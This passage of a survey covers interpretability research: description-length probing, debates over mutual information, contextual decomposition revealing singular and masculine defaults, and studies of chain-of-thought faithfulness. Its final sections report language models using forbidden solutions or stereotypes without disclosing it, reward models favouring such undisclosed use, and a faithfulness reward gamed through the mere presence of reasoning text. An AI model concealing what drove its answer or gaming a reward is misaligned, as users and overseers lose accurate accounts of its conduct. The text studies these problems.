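Here x and y are the hidden states and labels, and θ is the probe's weights. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a new distribution β. The first term measures how far β is from α, which gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels once the receiver has the probe. Weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits. Training minimises the sum, and removes units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

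The *online code* never sends the probe. Both sides agree on its design, its random starting weights and the way to train it. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any model. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived:

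$$L_{\text{online}}=\underbrace{t_1\log_2 K}_{\text{first block}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{m=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}}\log_2\tfrac{1}{p_j(y_m\mid x_m)}}_{\text{later blocks}}$$

K is the number of classes, S the number of blocks, and pⱼ the probability that a probe trained on the first tⱼ labels gives to a later label.

For example, sending 100 labels in four classes without learning takes log₂4 = 2 bits per label, or 200 bits in total. If the sender transmits the first ten labels this way and the probe then reduces the rest to one bit each, the total is 20 + 90 = 110 bits. If the probe needed 50 labels to find the same pattern, the total would be 100 + 50 = 150 bits. The two probes would be equally good by the end of training, but the pattern is harder to find in the second case.

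Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech test on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 contains word vectors that don't depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
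| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Sending the tags without any learning would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, yet they need a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on that layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter description length.

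The variational code gave similar totals at layer 1, 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random tags. The extra bits reflect the larger probe that random tags required. After training had removed the unnecessary units, that probe had 272 and 260 units left in its two hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 in the probe for real tags.

They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. On a larger set of part-of-speech data, layer 1 of the untrained copy still gave 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained model. Its online code was about 50% longer, at 294 kilobits compared with 192 for the trained model. This is good evidence that description length detects what training adds, which accuracy mostly misses. Using description length also removes the need to search for a probe with high selectivity. But it measures how easily a newly trained classifier can learn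 the labels, so the language model may still ignore a property that takes very few bits to transmit.

### The dispute over what "information" means

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the search for simple probes altogether. If the aim is to find out how much information hidden states R contain about a property T, they argued, the natural quantity is mutual information:

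$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden states are known. An imperfect probe overestimates H(T|R) and so underestimates the mutual information, H(T) − H(T|R). Pimentel and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between the hidden states encoding the property and the probe learning the task. They also asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language involves so much memorisation.

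They also proved that, by their argument, hidden states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. Two different sentences almost never produce identical hidden states, so the sentence could in principle be reconstructed from them. This is awkward because we would then learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

The proof is correct, but it mainly shows that mutual information is the wrong quantity for studying a model. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but someone without the key can't read it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that hidden states may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Description length is one reasonable definition.

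In their experiments, they compared multilingual BERT with simple word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It gave more information about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but at most 12% more. Part-of-speech tagging is a weak test of what a model has learned about sentences, because the word alone is usually enough to determine the tag. The 93.7% accuracy at ELMo's layer 0, which also ignores context, supports this.

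A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell's *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) revised the theory to allow for limited data. Their new measure is the amount of information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. It can be negative, because with very few examples a learner that uses BERT's long vectors predicts worse than one that ignores them. Pimentel and Cotterell object to description length because it grows without limit as the dataset grows, whereas their measure converges to a fixed value.

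That is a good reason not to compare raw code lengths from datasets of different sizes, but it matters much less for Voita and Titov's comparisons between layers, which all use the same labels. With a flexible enough probe, the new measure also eventually settles at the mutual information, which is the same for every representation that preserves the sentence. The measure is therefore useful for comparing models only while data are limited, and Pimentel and Cotterell plot it as a learning curve. The online code is closely related to the area under such a curve, so by 2021 the two sides disagreed more about the formula than about what to measure.

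### Probes in later research

Titov used the method again in *Subspace Chronicles*, with Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023). They applied the variational code to BERT at 58 points during training, with five random starts and nine tasks, for a total of 2,610 probes. Performance on part-of-speech tagging had nearly levelled off after 10,000 of the two million training steps, but the description length kept falling. The model was apparently still reorganising information when its accuracy alone would have suggested that learning was complete. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe the study as correlational and recommend interventions for anyone studying a particular task.

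*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) counts linear probes among the most widely used ways to extract concepts from language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as a baseline for judging them. Researchers now adapt these controls to new shortcuts that probes could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain-of-thought into another run will succeed. Copies from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. In all 50 cases, the real probes still beat control probes whose labels were shuffled among states at the same position.

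Probe accuracies also don't show which property shapes the hidden states more. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum, Chrupała and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a speech model's hidden states and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. To compare the properties' influence, they reverse the procedure and predict the hidden states from a list of properties, then leave one property out and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. This also helps separate properties that tend to occur together, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. They note that the method is still observational and can't show what the model uses.

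In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They removed the directions the probe relies on and measured how much the model's performance fell. They found that a property can be easy to read but matter little to the task. A model may store the same information in several directions, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) disputes that removing a single direction can show whether the model needs the information.

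In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma 2 to give false answers to true-or-false questions and examined a probe for truth in the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into thousands of features, few of them active at once. Only about 12% of the features with the most weight in the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing the shared features changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

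The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe's own features changed 8.5%, so the probe's features have some influence on the answer. Nearly all the changes caused by removing shared features were from "true" to "false", so removal did not make the model more honest. The features selected by a learned mask, which took account of how active each feature was as well as the probe's weights, changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the features with the largest weights.

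## Checking whether predictions rest on defaults, stereotypes or forbidden cues

In 2019, Zuidema's group used contextual decomposition to study why a language model chose singular or plural verbs, and "he" or "she". In 2025, Titov's group asked a similar question about chain-of-thought. They removed one cue from a prompt, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the written reasoning had mentioned the cue.

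### Dividing activations between a phrase and the rest

James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu introduced contextual decomposition in 2018 for the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, generalised it. The method runs the network on a sentence as usual and writes each hidden state h as β + γ, where β comes from a chosen phrase and γ from the rest. The network's last step multiplies h by a matrix D and adds constants b, which gives a score z for every word that could come next:

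$$z = D\beta + D\gamma + b$$

The phrase's contribution to the score of "greet", for example, is the entry for "greet" in Dβ.

The two parts are easy to keep apart while the network only adds numbers. But it also passes sums through curved functions such as tanh. The value of tanh(1 + 0.5) is 0.905, while tanh(1) and tanh(0.5) are 0.762 and 0.462, which add up to much more. The method therefore adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one raises the result, and averages over every possible order:

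| Order | Credit to 1 | Credit to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 first | 0.762 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 first | 0.443 | 0.462 |
| Average | 0.602 | 0.303 |

The averages add up to 0.905, as they should. Each average is called a Shapley value, after a method in game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

Multiplication causes a different problem. An LSTM updates its memory c at each word by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

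where f and i are gates, values between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content c̃ to add. Each gate depends on the phrase, on the other words and on *intercepts*, constants that the network learns in training and then applies to every sentence. Multiplying everything out gives 15 products, many of which mix the phrase with the rest. Murdoch and colleagues credited the phrase with only the five products that involve nothing but the phrase and the intercepts.

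Jumelet and colleagues let the researcher choose which products count toward a phrase's contribution. In "The boys near the car greet", the network has to keep the information that "boys" is plural until it reaches the verb, and the words in between help control when that information comes out. Their main setting therefore also credits the phrase when its content passes through a gate that other words control, but not when the phrase controls a gate on other words' content. Another setting leaves every word out of the phrase to measure what the intercepts contribute by themselves.

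### Singular and masculine as defaults

Jumelet and colleagues studied a two-layer LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. They measured how often the correct verb form scored higher than the wrong one, first with the full model and then with only part of the score. These are the results for sentences with a second noun between subject and verb:

| Subject / second noun | Full model | Subject's share | Intercepts' share | Subject's share without intercepts |
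|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular / singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| singular / plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| plural / singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| plural / plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The intercepts alone nearly always favour the singular verb, so the model defaults to the singular and needs evidence from the subject to choose a plural. Jumelet and colleagues also take the drop in accuracy from 99.2% to 93.0% as a sign that the model uses information beyond a singular subject. That evidence is weaker, because the output layer's constants favour plural verbs on average, and without them the subject's contribution gives the right verb 99.7% of the time.

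The default isn't always the more common form. For verbs, the default was singular, even though the plural verbs in the test occurred over five times as often in the training text as the singular ones. For pronouns, it was "he", which was nearly four times as frequent as "she".

The pronoun test used sentences like "The father likes the woman, because he/she", with 500 for each combination of genders. Either pronoun can be correct there, so accuracy can't show whether the model connects "she" with "woman". The decomposition showed that it does, with female nouns contributing more to "she" and male nouns more to "he". When both people in the sentence were women, the model scored "he" above "she" only 1.2% of the time.

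Jumelet and colleagues then replaced these nouns with jobs that are stereotypically male or female, such as "doctor" and "nurse". When both jobs were stereotypically female, "he" still outscored "she" in 84.6% of sentences. Stereotypically male jobs pushed the model towards "he" more strongly than words like "father" did, but stereotypically female jobs did not push it towards "she". The intercepts alone favoured "he" in every sentence. Part of this bias came from the output layer, where the constant is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". Without those constants, the remaining intercepts still favoured "he" in 85% to 98% of sentences.

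The size of these shares depends on a convention. Murdoch and colleagues always put the intercept first when they averaged over orders. In the tanh example, always putting 1 first would raise its credit from 0.602 to 0.762. Jumelet and colleagues used all the orders, but they disclosed that they had discovered the effect of this choice only after the paper was reviewed, and they published both sets of results. With the intercept first, the subject's share without intercepts gave the right answer in only 14.3% of singular/plural sentences, compared with 60.5% with all the orders. The singular and masculine defaults appeared both times, so the direction of the finding is solid, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

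The method has one clear advantage over erasure and masking because the model processes only ordinary, complete sentences. But the method doesn't feed the subject's share back into the network to test its effect, so the shares describe how to divide up one calculation and don't predict the result of an intervention.

### Attention models and known grammars

Kersten, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, extended the decomposition to a model that combines LSTMs with a single attention component. They trained English and Dutch versions and checked whether the subject contributed more to the matching verb form than to the other form. With plural subjects, the English attention model often chose the right verb even though the subject usually contributed more to the wrong one. In the simplest of these sentences, the model was right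 99.3% of the time, but the subject contributed more to the correct verb in only 11.7% of cases. Across all the plural conditions, this figure ranged from 2.3% to 15.7%. The ordinary LSTM scored higher on this measure in most conditions, but reached only 35.7% on the simplest English plurals.

The model's accuracy showed no similar preference for singular verbs, and Kersten and colleagues did not determine the cause. The way they extended the method may be partly responsible. For the new operations, they always computed the phrase's part first and assigned the remainder to everything else, without averaging over orders. They also counted an attribution as correct when it agreed with human intuition, which tests plausibility. A low score could therefore mean that the decomposition fails on attention, or that the model handles plurals in a way people don't expect.

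Shapley methods in general can handle attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that versions that vary the input and run the full model did well on language tasks, while explanations based purely on attention did notably worse.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks on artificial languages so that they could compare explanations with a known correct answer. In one language, a string was valid if its first two symbols were identical. In another, it had to consist of properly nested round and square brackets. The networks learned to separate valid from slightly corrupted strings with 100% accuracy, so they must have picked up the rule in some form. A faithful explanation should show a strong interaction between the symbols that the rule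 connects, such as an opening bracket and its partner. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, explains that such tasks give stronger guarantees because their solutions are less ambiguous than those of natural language tasks.

Jumelet and Zuidema tested methods that score pairs of symbols. On their scale, 1 means the right pair always ranks highest and about 0.5 is chance. The results depended heavily on what replaced a removed symbol. On the bracket language, the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to groups of inputs, scored 0.555 when zeros replaced the removed brackets. It scored 1.000 when the other type of bracket replaced them, and 0.989 when the replacements came from strings that fitted the remaining symbols. Archipelago never scored above 0.554. Jumelet and Zuidema did not include contextual decomposition, because its versions for interactions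 handle only neighbouring symbols.

Swapping bracket types works only because the researchers already know the grammar. The results also didn't carry over to RoBERTa, a larger transformer they tested on judging whether English sentences are grammatical. Zeros worked best there as the replacement when computing the Shapley interaction index, scoring 0.746. The score is based on the assumption that each word interacts most with the word it grammatically depends on. RoBERTa may not work that way, so a middling score could be due to the model as much as the method. Success on a small model with known rules doesn't guarantee success on a large one, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the Attribution Generalisation problem.

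In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024), Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues later applied a related index to language, speech and image models. They found, for instance, that words interact more strongly within idioms. This makes linguistic sense, but without a known correct answer, it can't show which index is faithful.

### Forbidden cues in chain-of-thought

Developers often use reward models to steer what large language models write, including explanations of their own answers. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) argue in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that this can make the explanations less faithful. A reward model receives the prompt and the response but not the process that produced the answer. If the prompt forbids the use of some information, a response that uses it without disclosing it can score higher than one that discloses it. They confirmed this with 200 maths problems, where correct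 responses that disclosed using forbidden solutions scored lower than correct responses that didn't mention them. The penalty disappeared when the prompt contained no ban.

Their maths task gives the model a "maths book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them, including the one it has to solve. The instructions forbid using these solutions. In the pronoun task, the model fills a gap with a male or female pronoun, for example in a sentence about a toolmaker whose service was praised to a client. The instructions forbid relying on stereotypes about jobs.

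To test whether the model relied on the forbidden cue, Ferreira and colleagues used *counterfactual prompts*, which are the same prompts with the cue replaced. They replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one, and "toolmaker" with a neutral word such as "person". They also measured the *acknowledgement rate*, the share of responses in which the model's reasoning mentions using the cue. If a cue strongly affects the answers but its acknowledgement rate is low, the reasoning often leaves out an important influence on the answers.

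The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 already did this before any further training. When it always chose the most probable next word, having the solution raised its maths accuracy by 18.1 percentage points but its acknowledgement rate by only 1.6. Ferreira and colleagues then sampled 16 responses per problem and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best. Compared with taking a single response, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgement fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. In the pronoun task, stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% and acknowledgement from 23.3% to 30.3%.

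The pronoun result is clearer evidence of growing reliance on the cue. The gap between the original and counterfactual prompts widened from 7.6 to 20.9 points for pronouns but narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 for maths. Much of the gain in maths accuracy therefore probably came from choosing better answers in general rather than from more copying.

### Giving the reward model evidence about the cue

The proposed remedy is to run the counterfactual prompt as well and compare the two answers. In one version, whenever the answers differ, a warning is added to the end of the response before the reward model scores it: "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The pronoun task has an equivalent warning about stereotypes. A stricter version adds the warning only if the original answer was correct (or stereotypical) and the counterfactual one wasn't.

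This method compares only outputs, so it can show that a cue made a difference, but not how the network used it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) incorrectly describes it as using information from the model's internal states.

Ferreira and colleagues trained Llama on pairs of responses, the highest- and lowest-scored of ten for each prompt. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer matched the cue, the reasoning didn't acknowledge the cue, and the counterfactual answer didn't match it. With the majority answer from 16 samples, the shares of unfaithful explanations were:

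| Training | Maths, larger reward model | Pronouns, larger reward model | Maths, smaller reward model | Pronouns, smaller reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary scores | 33.9% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.8% |
| Warning if answers differ | 35.2% | 7.5% | 33.6% | 2.4% |
| Stricter warning | 32.5% | 11.7% | 31.6% | 3.9% |

The remedy worked well for pronouns but barely helped in maths, where every trained model remained worse than the untrained one. The smaller reward model reduced unfaithful pronoun explanations even without the warning, so reward models don't always make explanations less faithful.

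The warning appears even when the response already states that the cue was used. It therefore penalises using the cue more directly than hiding it, and a model can improve its score by ignoring the cue without becoming more open about its use. Acknowledgement rates still typically rose compared with ordinary training. Random variation between samples can also make two answers differ when the cue had no effect, a problem the stricter version partly corrects.

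A counterfactual prompt can also fail to reveal a default. If a model chose "he" as readily for "person" as for "toolmaker", swapping the two words wouldn't change the answer, and the test would show no reliance on the job. Jumelet and colleagues found such a masculine default in their LSTM, but this doesn't establish that Llama has one.

Ferreira and colleagues say their main limitation is that they used only two controlled tasks. The method also needs good counterfactual prompts, which are difficult to write when a cue is hard to detect. They suggest having one language model find such cues and another rewrite the prompt. The language model that judged whether the reasoning acknowledged a cue is another weakness. On 100 responses checked by hand, it was right 95% of the time for maths but only 79% for pronouns, mostly because it reported acknowledgements that weren't there. The pronoun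 figures may therefore understate how often the reasoning left the cue out.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation that doesn't mention a cue might be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise this objection to tests that add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Their hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, the answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the answer. With three small models, when the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations failed this test.

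They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases, and the highest rate was 60%. Another test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one Llama model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test could be used. Sampling more responses also made it more likely that at least one would mention the professor hint. With 16 responses, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 but below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black squares.

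Zaman and Srivastava also separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. Let x be the plain prompt and c the reasoning the model wrote for it, with xₕ and cₕ the versions with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\big]$$

The direct effect is the effect of adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the same. The indirect effect is the effect of swapping in the reasoning written under the hint while leaving the hint out of the prompt. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The reasoning was therefore not just a justification added after the decision.

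This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning reveals what led the model to produce it. A model might argue for the professor's answer on other grounds, and that argument might then affect its final answer, but the reader still wouldn't know why the model argued for it. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out the hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful, not that all such explanations are faithful. Their automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint, but the results held when they kept only explanations without any of the hint's words.

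The objection affects the percentages from Ferreira and colleagues, which measure undisclosed reliance on a cue and may include cases where the reasoning is accurate but incomplete. It matters less for a user who has explicitly told the model not to look at the solutions. That user needs to know whether the model obeyed, so an explanation that omits this is misleading even if every algebraic step is genuine. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that measured faithfulness also depends on how and where the prompt delivers the cue.

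*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 paper by Fazl Barez and others, recommends checking written reasoning with causal methods, including counterfactual interventions, before relying on it as an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava's title is a reply to that paper, but they largely agree with this recommendation, since they also want causal tests alongside hint-based ones.

Titov's group doesn't seem to have published a follow-up to the 2025 study, which appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Neither ML Anthology's *Titov, Ivan* page nor the 2026 news on Titov's website mentions a later paper on the question.

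Other researchers have tried rewarding faithfulness directly, with mixed results. In *Why2Speak* (2026), rewarding a model for depending on its written reasoning did not measurably improve faithfulness, probably because the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content. Results also varied more between repeated training runs than between types of reward, so a gain from a single run would be weak evidence. *CRoS* (2026), published two months later, reports that a causality reward based on scrambled chains of thought improved both accuracy and faithfulness.
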